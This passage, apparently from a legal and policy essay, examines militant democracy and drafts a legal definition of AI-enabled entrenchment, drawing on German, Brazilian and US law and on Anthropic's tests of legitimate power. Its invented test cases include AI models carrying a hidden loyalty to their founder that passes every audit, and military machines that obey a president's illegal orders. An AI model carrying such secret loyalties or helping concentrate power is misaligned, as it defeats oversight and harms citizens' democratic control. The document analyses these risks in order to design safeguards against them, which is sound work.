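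The judges could annul the vote because other people carried out their decision. The electoral bureau stopped the voting at home and abroad, and the government set a new date. Iohannis resigned in February 2025 instead of using the extra time to stay in office, and an interim president served until the rerun. Ștefan (2025), in *Ploiesti Court of Appeal suspends execution of Constitutional Court's decision*, reports that on 24 April a single appeal judge declared the annulment void. A higher court overturned this ruling the next day, and the election went ahead on 4 May. The president in the first test case has already ignored a supreme court and would have no more reason to obey an order to hold a new election.

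Annulling an election would not affect the founder, who has not rigged a vote and can work with whichever party wins, so the same AI models would advise the next government. In Romania, too, the consequences fell on a candidate and the voters. The judges wrote that platforms should have to disclose who pays for political advertising, but they imposed nothing on TikTok.

After six years of appointing judges, the elected majority could benefit from the precedent. Its judges could annul an opposition victory on the ground that it owed too much to algorithms, without a complaint, a hearing or an estimate of the votes affected. If the constitution kept the incumbent in office until a successor was sworn in, as Romania's does, the ruling would extend the majority's hold on power, and the judges could repeat it after the next defeat. The Venice Commission recommends that the highest electoral body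 take such decisions first, subject to review by a court, and that the interim period be as short as possible. A caretaker president and a fixed date for the rerun would also reduce the temptation to annul, because an annulment would no longer keep its beneficiaries in office.

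## Whether these measures protect democracy, and the alternatives

Critics of militant democracy think it is as open to abuse as the Romanian precedent, because someone must decide who democracy's enemies are. Its defenders reply that doing nothing also harms people. The evidence on past bans is too limited to settle the argument, but some ways of protecting democracy don't require anyone to identify its enemies, and some of these suit AI better than a ban does.

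### Who decides who the enemy is

The political theorists Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman made the most fundamental version of this objection in 2017. Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, discuss it at length. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A decision is democratic when the members of a political community make it as equals.
2. A ban on a party changes who can take part as an equal, so it redraws the community's boundaries.
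3. The community cannot draw those boundaries democratically, because it would first have to know who may vote on them. If the suspected enemies vote, they judge their own case. If they don't, somebody has already excluded them.
4. No earlier rule can settle the question either, so whoever decides it does so arbitrarily.

Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman add that the people who hold this power can extend it to ordinary rivals, thereby "doing the work of the enemies of democracy for them". West Germany, for example, barred people with far-left sympathies from the civil service. According to Verfassungsblog, petitioners in Slovenia asked the constitutional court to ban two left-wing parties, one of them the moderate Social Democrats. The court rejected the petition as unfounded, so the case shows both that people are tempted to misuse party bans and that judges can refuse them.

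Baume and Ragazzoni dispute the third step. In February 2020, Swiss voters extended the country's anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation, which suggests that a democratic vote can separate acceptable from unacceptable speech. But the law limits what people may say without excluding anyone from politics. The people whose speech it restricts could vote in the referendum, and they can still campaign for repeal.

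The fourth step is easier to attack. A constitution can state in advance what a party may not do, as the Basic Law does, and a court can apply that rule to parties that did not exist when it was written. Judges still have discretion, and the Federal Constitutional Court used considerable discretion when it rewrote its own test in 2017. But judges have similar discretion over most constitutional rights, and few people conclude that all constitutional law is arbitrary. The objection is a good reason for narrow rules and independent judges, but it does not prove that every ban is illegitimate.

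### Kelsen's refusal

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen rejected exclusion altogether. He set out his position in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, and kept to it after the Nazis persecuted him for his Jewish origins and after the war. He thought democracy was vulnerable, and called it the form of government that defends itself least against its opponents.

Kelsen's argument starts from relativism, the view that nobody can prove political values to be absolutely true. If nobody can, every citizen's political opinion deserves equal regard, and no one may impose a supposedly higher truth on the rest. Laws still have to bind people who dislike them, and this is best justified if the laws match the will of as many people as possible, which means majority rule. Since the majority may be wrong, the minority must be free to speak and must have a full opportunity to become the majority. Debate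 between the two encourages compromise, which protects the minority from extreme decisions. Kelsen concluded that a democracy which holds out against the majority's will is no longer a democracy, and that democrats should stay true to democratic principles even while their democracy is being destroyed.

Baume and Ragazzoni find several weak points in Kelsen's position. The majority has little reason to compromise with some religious or linguistic minorities, because they will never become the majority. Some disputes over ultimate values allow no compromise. Kelsen also limited his tolerance to the peaceful expression of opinions. He admitted that it can be hard to tell spreading ideas from preparing a coup, but he thought a democracy had to accept that danger.

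A relativist need not accept Kelsen's conclusion. *Militant Constitutionalism and the Paradoxes of Liberalism* (Tinnevelt, 2025) contrasts him with the German jurist Gustav Radbruch, who was also a relativist. Radbruch argued that a relativist can tolerate every opinion except one that claims to be absolute, and that a democracy may therefore act against parties that want to abolish it permanently.

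Kelsen's objection is weak in two of the test cases. The president's machines use force, which Kelsen never asked democracies to tolerate, and a hidden instruction in the founder's models is not an opinion anyone expresses. The elected majority looks like a government he would defend, except that after six years its opponents can win 55 per cent of the vote and still lose, so they no longer have the full opportunity they are due under his own theory. That theory leaves open who may then intervene.

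### Two democratic replies

Some defenders of militant democracy try to justify it without claiming to know which political values are true. The American political theorist Alexander Kirshner starts from the idea that everyone, including people who oppose democracy, has an equal interest in taking part in politics. According to *Militant Democracy and Its Critics* (Malkopoulou and Kirshner, 2019), he does not think political rules can be neutral about outcomes. When one group tries to take away another's vote, the state cannot satisfy both, and a person's interest in keeping a vote outweighs someone else's interest in removing it. A state that stands aside may therefore do more wrong than one that acts. But the people it acts against keep their equal interest in taking part, so the state should target their anti-democratic actions and leave them free to vote and organise.

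His example is the US Voting Rights Act of 1965, which gave the federal government control over changes to election rules in places that had long kept Black citizens from voting. The Act did not bar any politician from standing for office or require anyone to be declared an enemy of democracy. But a law against actions can still involve a disputed judgment about who is likely to commit them. Congress had to decide which places to supervise, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula it used because the data behind it were decades old.

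*Weerbare democratie* (Rijpkema, 2015) builds on the Dutch jurist George van den Bergh, who defended party bans in a 1936 lecture. In a democracy, people make decisions, live with the consequences and can change their minds. Abolishing democracy is the one decision they can't peacefully reverse, since it destroys the means of reversing it. A democracy may therefore block that decision while remaining neutral about all the others.

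This "self-correction" depends on regular free elections, real competition between parties, and free speech. Rijpkema would allow a ban only if a party threatens one of them. This test is narrower than requiring parties to endorse a list of constitutional values, so it gives a government less room for abuse. As in his later work with Molier, he would weigh the danger against the harm a ban does. He considers a ban too late once a party is about to win, as the Islamic Salvation Front was in Algeria.

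Nitzschner, in *Democratising militant democracy?*, welcomes attempts to give the doctrine a democratic basis but doubts that they will succeed. One difficulty for Rijpkema's self-correction argument is that peoples have sometimes recovered from dictatorship without a war, as Spain did after Franco died in 1975. These recoveries were possible partly because the old regime's officials and officers went along with the change. If machines had replaced those people, recovery might have been impossible. The argument is therefore stronger against AI-enabled entrenchment than against the fascist parties Van den Bergh had in mind.

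### What happened after party bans

Opponents of bans have long predicted that a banned party will start again under another name, or that its supporters will go underground and turn violent. The British political scientist Tim Bale compared three cases, and Rijpkema cites the results as evidence that neither outcome is inevitable.

| Party | What followed | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
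| Refah, Turkey | A less anti-democratic successor | Pressure from the army, which had already forced Refah out of government |
| Vlaams Blok, Belgium | A less anti-democratic successor | The other parties' refusal to govern with it |
| Batasuna, Spain | Its leader began a process towards peace | Police action against ETA, the armed Basque group |

These findings describe what the parties and their leaders did afterwards. They cannot show what would have happened without a ban, and three cases are too few to separate its effect from other causes. The effect also may not last. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, led the successor party AKP into government and later weakened Turkey's courts and press. Vlaams Blok's successor, Vlaams Belang, came second in the Flemish election of 2024. A ban may lead politicians to write a milder programme without making them less popular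 or changing how they would use power.

The design of a ban also seems to matter. The Czech Workers' Party had a successor ready before the judges ruled, so its members could simply join that. Rijpkema would outlaw such successors and strip members of parliament of their seats if they try to revive the banned party. But he also wants former members to get a real second chance, because the stigma of having belonged to a far-right group makes it harder to leave the far right. Other parties should also take up the issues the banned party raised.

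Some evidence supports including extremists instead. Baume and Ragazzoni cite the political scientists Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug, who think inclusion promotes a democratic spirit better than ostracism does. They studied anti-immigration parties that other parties had shunned, so their research is only indirect evidence about legal bans.

A further problem for all these studies is that bans are easiest to enforce where democracy is already strong. Schupmann quotes the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller's remark that countries able to have militant democracy probably do not need it, while those that need it cannot have it. Müller doubts that an attempt to ban the Nazis in 1932, when they had 37 per cent of the vote, could have saved the Weimar Republic. If he is right, most successful bans will have been in countries where democracy might have survived without them.

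### More defensive laws, and more illiberal ones

*Specifying the Outer Boundaries of Constitutional Self-Defense in Liberal Democratic States* (2026) tracks laws on speech, assembly and association in twelve European countries from 2000 to 2022. The researchers listed 148 types of restriction and classed half as defensive and half as illiberal. A defensive restriction had to address serious harm to the state, the democratic process or liberal values such as human dignity, and be general and clear enough to limit official discretion. Restrictions that failed either condition were classed as illiberal.

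Defensive and illiberal restrictions both grew in all three areas of law, although defensive restrictions grew proportionally more. Laws against hate speech and terrorism account for much of the increase. Protection of the democratic process itself, the traditional purpose of militant democracy, changed little. The most common fault in the illiberal restrictions was weak safeguards. Poland, Greece and Hungary, for instance, now let authorities ban assemblies in advance without assessing the risk. Hungary also restricted speech to protect the "majority nation".

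The figures support the worry that restrictions accumulate and that some of them do not defend democracy. But they do not show that defensive laws cause illiberal ones, since terrorism or the pandemic could have produced both. The researchers coded what statutes permit, not how often officials used them or whether democracy became safer as a result. Their benchmarks are also debatable. Someone who thinks the state should never punish hateful speech would classify several of the laws differently.

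### The social model

Malkopoulou and Norman, in *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, see militant democracy as elitist because it trusts unelected institutions more than the people's own judgment. They compare it with two alternatives. In Kelsen's procedural model, a democracy keeps its rules equally open to everyone and accepts the result. They think this avoids exclusion but ignores the social inequalities that prevent many citizens from using their formal rights. They prefer a social model that would keep politics open and reduce those inequalities. It draws on the Weimar jurist Hermann Heller, who warned that relations between majority and minority could turn into violent power struggles, and on the Danish jurist Alf Ross.

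The philosopher Kjartan Koch Mikalsen defends a similar approach in *Democratic Self-Defense*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He favours redistribution and social security, which could ease conflicts before anyone needs to consider bans. He points to studies that link concentrated wealth to disproportionate influence over legislation, and rising inequality to falling trust in democratic institutions. This evidence makes the approach plausible, but it doesn't establish that redistribution would win back voters who have already turned to an authoritarian party.

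Some critics call the social model elitist too, because it seems to treat people's political views as symptoms of their economic position. Mikalsen answers that everyone can be swayed in non-rational ways, and that one can say inequality makes a society more vulnerable to demagogues without denying that its citizens can reason. He adds that elected officials have a duty to maintain democratic institutions and would be negligent if they ignored a known cause of instability.

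The social model is slow, and it works by reducing popular support for anti-democratic politics. It could have helped against the elected majority, which began by winning an honest election. But the founder doesn't need popular support, and neither does the president once the machines are in place. Redistribution would matter more in the founder's case if it also spread ownership of AI companies, since that would limit what one person could do with the wealth those companies produce.

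AI might also help citizens take part in politics. *Can AI Save Democracy?* (Wordliczek, 2026) presents AI tools as an alternative to militant democracy and matches examples to electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian aims. Such tools could reduce frustration with politics, but if citizens debated a bill through the founder's software, the founder could control that debate too.

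### Constitutional limits and the people who uphold them

Tinnevelt argues that scholars have focused too much on keeping anti-democrats out of power. He wants more attention to "militant constitutionalism", which limits what anyone can do once in power. Its tools include the separation of powers, term limits, restrictions on executive orders, independent judges and strong constitutional review. It also protects the media and campaigning organisations, which help expose abuses. Tinnevelt thinks democracies need both approaches.

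Such limits are of little use if nobody respects them. Tinnevelt discusses the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's claim that the liberal state depends on conditions it cannot itself guarantee. It needs citizens who support it freely, and it would stop being liberal if it forced them to. But it can encourage that support through education, effective rights, a decent standard of living and real participation. Tinnevelt adds that citizens and officials need a constitutional ethos as well as a democratic one, which means they must accept the constitution's limits and be confident that others do too.

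This account does not deal well with rulers who have already silenced their critics, a problem Tinnevelt himself believes it can solve only in part. Others doubt that disaffected voters want constitutional limits. In Verfassungsblog, Bojan Bugaric argues that governing elites moved too many economic decisions to central banks, courts and regulators, and that restoring the old arrangements would feed the resentment that helps populists.

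A democratic ethos, like an official's duty of loyalty, binds only people. If machines replace most soldiers and officials, the public's attachment to the constitution may stay just as strong while the number of people whose attachment matters shrinks to a few engineers and commanders. How those few are trained, hired and supervised then becomes a constitutional question.

### Naming a person or setting rules for everyone

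*Battle, competition, and game* describes a tradition in German thought that treats the protection of democracy as something like market regulation rather than a battle. The comparison is helpful for AI because a competition authority can refuse a merger that would give one firm too much market power without showing that the buyer has bad intentions.

A measure against the founder personally would require a judgment about intent, and a mistake could ruin an innocent person. Müller would restrict an individual's political rights only in exceptional circumstances, when someone with great resources is about to subvert democracy, and would keep the restrictions narrow in scope and time. The founder has the resources, but outsiders cannot see whether the founder is about to subvert democracy.

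General rules avoid that question. One option is to spread access, so that no small group has the strongest models to itself. A law could give parliament, the courts and the opposition the same systems that a developer's own executives use, which would let the opposition check the majority's constituency maps with equally good software. But every new user might steal a model or use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The law could limit access to vetted institutions and require dangerous functions to be switched off. Someone would then have to choose the institutions, which would bring back part of the arbitrariness problem. It would be milder, though, because a party left off the list could still stand for election.

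Dividing control weakens security less. If several people who do not answer to one another must approve any change to a model's training, a thief or a corrupt engineer can do less alone. Honest companies would need more staff and face delays. An urgent repair during a cyberattack might have to wait for approval, so the rule would need an emergency procedure with a review afterwards. The rule would fail if every approver depended on the founder or relied on the founder's models to check the change.

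Transparency would have exposed the problematic wording in the president's contract, but it would do less about the founder, whose models pass every audit. Publishing full training records could also show attackers where a model's safeguards are weak, and publishing military specifications would help foreign armies. Confidential inspection reduces these risks but requires the public to trust the inspectors.

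All three rules would burden companies that have done nothing wrong. That is a real drawback, but a familiar one from banking, where honest firms submit to audits and nobody takes this as an accusation. The arbitrariness objection is also much weaker here, because parliament can adopt such rules by ordinary procedure, the companies and their supporters can argue against them, and a later parliament can repeal them. Even Kelsen could have accepted rules made this way. The remaining danger is a rule that is worded generally but applies to only one company, for instance through a size threshold met only by a company whose owner has criticised the government.

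Easy repeal is also a weakness, because the elected majority could abolish the rules in its first year. Putting them in the constitution would help only if the majority could not amend it. In Germany, an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, so a party with two-thirds of the Bundestag's seats would still need the support of the state governments, which hold the votes in the Bundesrat.

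## Turning the doctrine into a definition for AI law

Rules that apply to everyone still have to define what they prohibit. German law can supply most of a definition of AI-enabled entrenchment, and Brazilian criminal law and one AI company's rules for its own models offer useful comparisons. The draft definition below is an illustration and does not come from any existing bill. The three test cases are also invented.

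A person commits AI-enabled entrenchment if:

1. the person's conduct abolishes, suspends or undermines free and equal elections, the right to opposition, the possibility of removing the government, the duty of public authorities to obey the law, or the independence of the courts;
2. the person uses force, threatens serious harm, deceives others or abuses public powers;
3. an AI system does work for which the person would otherwise need people who could refuse;
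4. there are specific and weighty indications that the conduct could succeed.

The definition applies to anyone, in or out of office, acting alone or with others, whatever their motive. Only the constitutional court can make a binding finding that someone meets it.

### Protected principles

The Federal Constitutional Court's three elements are too broad for an engineer or a procurement officer to check a system against, but German statutes break them into smaller parts. Section 92 of the criminal code, available in English as Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code (Strafgesetzbuch)*, lists six constitutional principles. Five are in the draft, and the sixth is the exclusion of all tyranny and arbitrary rule. The law on the domestic intelligence service, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetz* (1990), lists the same six and adds the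 human rights in the Basic Law.

The draft omits tyranny and arbitrary rule because politicians accuse each other of both all the time. It omits human rights because otherwise any AI product that violated someone's privacy might count as attempted entrenchment. The drawback of omitting human rights is that a government could use AI to humiliate a minority without meeting the definition, as long as the minority kept its votes and access to the courts. Other laws would have to deal with such treatment.

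The principle most relevant to entrenchment, that the government can be removed, was added to the list later. *Erster Mündlicher Bericht des Ausschusses für Rechtswesen und Verfassungsrecht* (Laforet, Arndt and colleagues, 1951) proposed an early version for a Bundestag committee that included the government's responsibility to parliament but not the possibility of removing it. A ruler who answered questions in parliament but could never lose office might have satisfied that version.

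The committee also reserved its most serious offence for attempts to abolish or suspend a principle, and used "undermining" only in lesser offences. The draft uses the wider wording because the founder and the elected majority leave every principle formally in force. Its other clauses are meant to keep the definition narrow.

### Conduct without violence

In 2021 Brazil repealed a national security law from its military dictatorship and added crimes against democratic institutions to its penal code. Article 359-L punishes anyone who tries, by violence or serious threat, to abolish the democratic state by preventing or restricting the exercise of constitutional powers. Article 359-M covers attempts to depose the legitimate government by the same means. Both articles make the attempt itself a crime, which makes sense because a successful coup is unlikely to be prosecuted. According to MercoPress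 (2021), a coup attempt carries up to 12 years in prison.

President Jair Bolsonaro signed the law. After his supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, Mother Jones' *A Law Signed by Bolsonaro Paved the Way for Authorities to Prosecute* (2023) reported that criminal law experts thought prosecutors could use the law against them. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro himself of both crimes. The articles could apply to him because they describe conduct and mention no ideology.

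In *Projeto de Lei*, Gonçalves (2025), a member of Brazil's lower house, proposed repealing both articles to protect free expression, freedom of assembly and legal certainty. The requirement of violence or serious threat addresses most of the concern about speech. Legal certainty is a better objection because neither article mentions a prospect of success, so judges may disagree about whether a riot that could never have toppled the government was an attempt to topple it.

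Like the German law on high treason, the Brazilian articles would cover the president only once the machines close parliament, and would not cover the founder or the elected majority. But the same reform created a crime that doesn't require violence. MercoPress reports a sentence of up to six years for disrupting an election or its result, for example by interfering with electronic ballot boxes. A legislature can therefore punish a non-violent method if it describes the method precisely.

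The German committee of 1951 had gone further. Alongside high treason, which required force, Laforet and colleagues proposed a crime called "constitutional treason". It applied to anyone who set out to abolish or suspend a constitutional principle by abusing or usurping public powers, and judges could impose a life sentence in especially serious cases. Today's criminal code has no such offence. The draft's fourth type of conduct is based on this proposal, which would have covered attackers who already hold office. However, the word "abuse" is open to misuse, because a new government could prosecute its predecessors for laws it merely disliked. The draft still uses the word, partly because it defines a ground for regulation and not a crime.

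Section 89 of the current code is the best model for a rule about machines. It punishes anyone who systematically influences soldiers or police officers to undermine their readiness to protect the constitutional order, and who thereby intentionally supports efforts against the state or its constitutional principles. An engineer who trains an army's robots to favour the founder does to machines what this section forbids doing to soldiers, but the section does not apply because robots are not members of the armed forces. Parliament could close this gap by extending the section to AI systems that perform a soldier's or police officer's duties.

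### AI, danger and the people covered

Under the third clause, AI must replace people whose refusal could have stopped the plan. If any use of AI were enough, the definition would cover a general who asked a chatbot to proofread a coup speech. Courts can investigate whether AI replaced such people by, for example, finding out how many staff the task used to need.

The fourth clause copies the potentiality requirement from the 2017 judgment on the NPD. It exempts plotters who have no prospect of success from the most severe consequences, which the Brazilian articles do not expressly do.

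German intelligence law is a poor model for deciding whom to cover. It mainly concerns "politically determined" conduct in or for a group, but the founder would say the motive was commercial and might have no human accomplices. Under the 2017 version of the law, a lone individual's conduct counted if it aimed at violence or worked in a way that could seriously damage a protected interest. *Zur Bewertung politischer Aussagen im Lichte der freiheitlich demokratischen Grundordnung* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2023) describes a later version, under which a lone individual's conduct must be directed at abolishing or suspending one of the principles. The 2017 wording suits AI better because it also covers conduct based on the damage one person could do.

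The same briefing confirms that a hostile statement alone is not enough, as with party bans. The draft follows this rule, so a founder does not meet the definition just by publishing essays against democracy.

As with party bans, a court makes the final finding. A quarter of the members of parliament should be able to apply for a finding, so that starting a case does not depend on ministers.

### Anthropic's tests of legitimate power

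Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and gives three main tests of legitimacy. The first is process, or whether people gain power by fair means, such as winning elections or building better products, rather than by fraud, coercion, deception or getting around legal limits. The second is accountability, or whether elections, courts, the press or other institutions can still check the power. The third is transparency, since secrecy is often a sign that something is wrong. Claude should also consider how much power is at stake and whether the harm could be reversed.

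The process test corresponds to the draft's second clause and the accountability test to its first. The draft has no general transparency test, because parties and companies have many legitimate secrets, but it treats deception as a form of conduct. The president's contract would fail the accountability test from the start, even though the president won a fair election and signed it openly. The founder fails all three tests. The elected majority is the hardest case here too, because it acts openly and follows the correct procedures.

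Anthropic's tests guide a model that has to respond within seconds, often without knowing who is asking. A statute can require more evidence and a hearing, and it needs a decision-maker other than the company. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary published by the California Law Review, praises the seriousness of Anthropic's document and notes that Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. But Anthropic writes the document and trains the model. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that constitutional language risks obscuring who has the power to shape the AI and who is accountable for it.

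The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, makes a related criticism in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. It finds that the constitution directs the model but gives users no assurances, and includes little about how anyone could hold Anthropic to its aims. If the founder's company had a similar document, the founder could rewrite it or train the models to ignore it. A legislature can borrow the tests, but it has to give somebody outside the company the power to apply them.

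### Six test cases

The definition must also exclude innocent actors, so the draft needs testing against three more hypothetical cases. In the first, an opposition party runs its campaign almost entirely with AI, sends ten million personalized messages, some of them exaggerated, and wins. In the second, a company supplies 90% of a country's AI services because its models are the best, and warns that it will move thousands of jobs abroad if parliament passes a new tax. In the third, an armed group occupies the parliament building, and the government uses autonomous machines to retake it and keeps it closed for a week under an emergency law.

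| Case | Result under the first draft | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| President | Covered, but three years late | Define a risk that requires no intention |
| Founder | Uncertain, because no listed principle clearly fits | Protect public bodies from hidden control |
| Elected majority | Each law passes when judges examine it alone | Assess a series of acts together |
| AI-heavy campaign | Wrongly covered, as deception | Limit which deceptions of voters count |
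| Dominant company | Wrongly covered, as a threat of serious harm | Require control over an essential service |
| Lawful military use | Wrongly covered, as force that suspends parliament's work | Exempt authorised force that parliament and courts can end |

German election law helps define which campaign deception to cover. The election offences in the Bundeswahlleiterin's *German Criminal Code (StGB)* (2019) punish deception only if it leads people to misunderstand what they are voting for on the ballot, to abstain, or to cast an invalid vote. This would cover a chatbot that gives opposition supporters the wrong polling day, but not one that exaggerates the other side's tax plans. Campaign law would still govern covert funding and fake accounts.

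The dominant company's warning is ordinary lobbying, however unpleasant. It stops being lobbying if the company can switch off the payment system before the state can replace it, and uses this power to dictate how parliament votes. The 1951 committee included a similar idea in its sabotage offence, which expressly covered lockouts and strikes that shut down railways or power supplies, if the aim was to undermine the constitution. Mentioning strikes is risky because a government could use such a law against trade unions. The third clause prevents this here because a strike consists of people refusing to work.

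The amended text covers the founder by borrowing from German intelligence law, which separately protects constitutional bodies and their members from unlawful interference with their official duties. Secretly steering a ministry's advice is such interference, even if elections and courts continue as before.

The example of the elected majority shows a weakness in the third clause. Human consultants drew unfair constituencies long before AI, and a party needs only a few consultants to do it. The tax inspections are a stronger case, because human inspectors told to pick out opposition donors might have refused or gone to the press. An AI statute could therefore cover the inspections, but electoral law would have to deal with the map, and no definition can make captured courts apply either law fairly.

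With these amendments, the text reads as follows.

AI-enabled entrenchment is conduct, in one act or several taken together, that:

1. abolishes, suspends or undermines free and equal elections, the right to opposition, the possibility of removing the government, the duty of public authorities to obey the law, the independence of the courts, or the ability of public bodies to decide without hidden or coercive control;
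2. uses force, abuses public powers, deceives a public body about whom an AI system serves, deceives voters about how, when or for what they are voting, or threatens to stop an essential service before the state could replace it;
3. relies on AI for work that would otherwise need people who could refuse; and
4. has succeeded or, on specific and weighty indications, could succeed.

The definition applies whether or not the person holds office, acts alone or has a political motive. Force authorised by statute is exempt as long as parliament and the courts can end it. An *entrenchment risk* is an arrangement that would enable one person or a small group to do these things, whatever they intend. Only the constitutional court can make a binding finding of entrenchment.

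The president will claim the exemption for authorised force, but will lose it once the machines violate the supreme court's rulings. The definition of risk applies earlier, on the day the president signs the contract.

### Consequences that match the danger

A single severe sanction would make regulators hesitate until it was too late. The draft works better with three levels.

| Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
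|---|---|---|
| An entrenchment risk | Risk assessment, and a report on who can change the system and whose orders it follows | The developer or ministry, checked by an independent inspector |
| Factual indications of misuse or concealment, plus the capacity to do serious harm | Licence conditions, such as joint approval of updates or a second supplier | A regulator, with quick appeal to a court |
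| A finding that all parts of the definition apply | Break-up or dissolution | The constitutional court, by a two-thirds majority |

Between the second and third levels, a state could also stop buying from a company, much as Germany can withdraw funding from a hostile party that it cannot ban.

German intelligence services need "factual indications" before they may begin to collect information. Bavaria's law, Gesetze Bayern's *BayVSG*, then grades the groups they watch, placing a group in the higher category if, for example, it goes to considerable lengths to hide its existence, organisation, aims or activities. This is a good test for secret loyalties in AI. A company could keep its model's design from competitors, but hiding from a customer whom the model serves would put the company in the higher category.

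The second level also requires a capacity for serious harm because of a dispute in Hesse. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), the group that compiled the evidence against the AfD, criticised a bill there that would have put any group that committed crimes to pursue its aims in the higher category. Putting up stickers could have been enough, even if the group could not seriously harm the constitutional order. Similarly, an AI company should not face licence conditions just for filing a report late.

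Ambiguous evidence can be enough to justify an investigation but not a severe sanction. German courts normally read an ambiguous political statement in the speaker's favour, as they did for Compact. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that intelligence services may, as an exception, treat the more serious meaning as a reason to investigate, though some scholars dispute this. Similarly, an unexplained bias in a ministry's AI adviser could justify further tests, but not breaking up the company that made it.

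The inspector should have few powers of its own. Germany's domestic intelligence service cannot give orders to the police or ask them to do what it may not do itself, and it must choose the mildest suitable measure. If an AI inspector had similar limits, a minister who captured it would gain information but no control over the models.

Several of Forethought's recommendations could become licence conditions: security rules that bind even senior executives, a ban on using government AI for partisan purposes, and a rule that nobody may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that one person cannot remove all of them alone, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

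Reporting is hardest where the system is secret. Under section 93 of the German criminal code, facts that violate the free democratic basic order are not state secrets. Telling the press about a secret clause that puts a president's orders above the law would therefore probably not count as revealing a state secret. But giving the clause to a foreign power can still carry the penalty for treason, and a separate offence covers officials who disclose secrets and endanger important public interests. Someone who discloses a secret in the mistaken belief that it is illegal is generally protected only if they first sought help from a member of the Bundestag. An AI statute could build on this by letting any procurement officer or engineer take a contract with such a clause to a member of parliament with security clearance.

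### Adapting the definition to the United States

The United States could adopt the draft more easily than the German doctrine behind it. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects even calls for revolution unless the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A party like the NPD would not face a ban. The Constitution also forbids laws that punish particular people or groups without a trial. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on this rule to strike down a law that kept Communist Party members out of trade union office. A statute that named the founder could fail for the same reason, but courts would be much less likely to strike down one that applied to every supplier of military AI.

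The draft restricts speech mainly by prohibiting two forms of deception. Lying to a government customer about what a product does is close to fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Supreme Court indicated in 2018 that states may forbid messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Broader rules carry more legal risk. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content in elections. Companies could also argue that mandatory risk reports unconstitutionally compel speech, and whether they succeed may depend on how factual the reports are.

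Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment offers less help. After *Trump v. Anderson*, states can still apply its ban on oath-breaking insurrectionists to state offices, as a New Mexico judge did in 2022 when he removed a county commissioner who took part in the attack on the Capitol. Congress could pass a law enforcing the ban against federal candidates, but the law would have to concern insurrection, so a hidden loyalty that involved no force would probably not be enough. The section does not cover the founder, who has never held office or sworn the required oath.

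Any personal sanction would be difficult to enforce against a president. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and how far this covers an illegal order to the armed forces is unsettled. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Gultasli in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that the ruling has encouraged federal officials to act as though the law did not apply to them. The draft's lower levels avoid the problem because they regulate machines and contracts. Congress controls military spending and can make rules for the armed forces, so it could refuse to pay for weapons that obey illegal orders. A president might object that this interferes with the commander-in-chief's powers, and could veto the bill.

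An independent regulator is harder to create in the United States than in Germany. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Huq, the Supreme Court embraced the theory that presidents have almost unlimited power to dismiss executive officials. Defenders say this makes officials answer to someone voters elected, but it would also let the president in the first test case dismiss the person inspecting the army's machines. Congress could put the inspector under its own authority, but the inspector could then only investigate and report, because officials who answer to Congress may not execute the law.

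The Constitution's Guarantee Clause offers no remedy against an elected majority that has entrenched itself in Congress. It protects the states, by requiring the United States to guarantee each of them a republican form of government. Federal courts have almost never enforced the clause since *Luther v. Borden* (1849), when two rival governments claimed to rule Rhode Island and the Supreme Court left the choice between them to the political branches. Congress can still use it, as it did when it set conditions for the southern states after the Civil War. The Supreme Court also held in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of constituencies to favour one party. Huq counts gerrymandering among the ways American democracy is eroding "under the cover of law".

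The federal structure is the best protection, as it may be in Germany. Huq points out that states and local authorities run American elections, which makes it hard for a federal government to take control of them. States could also adopt the draft for companies that supply their own agencies. Their attorneys general could then sue a founder whose models deceived a state treasury, without waiting for the federal government to act. They would have more trouble challenging the president's contract, because a state cannot regulate the federal army, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury, who may be hard to find before the machines act.
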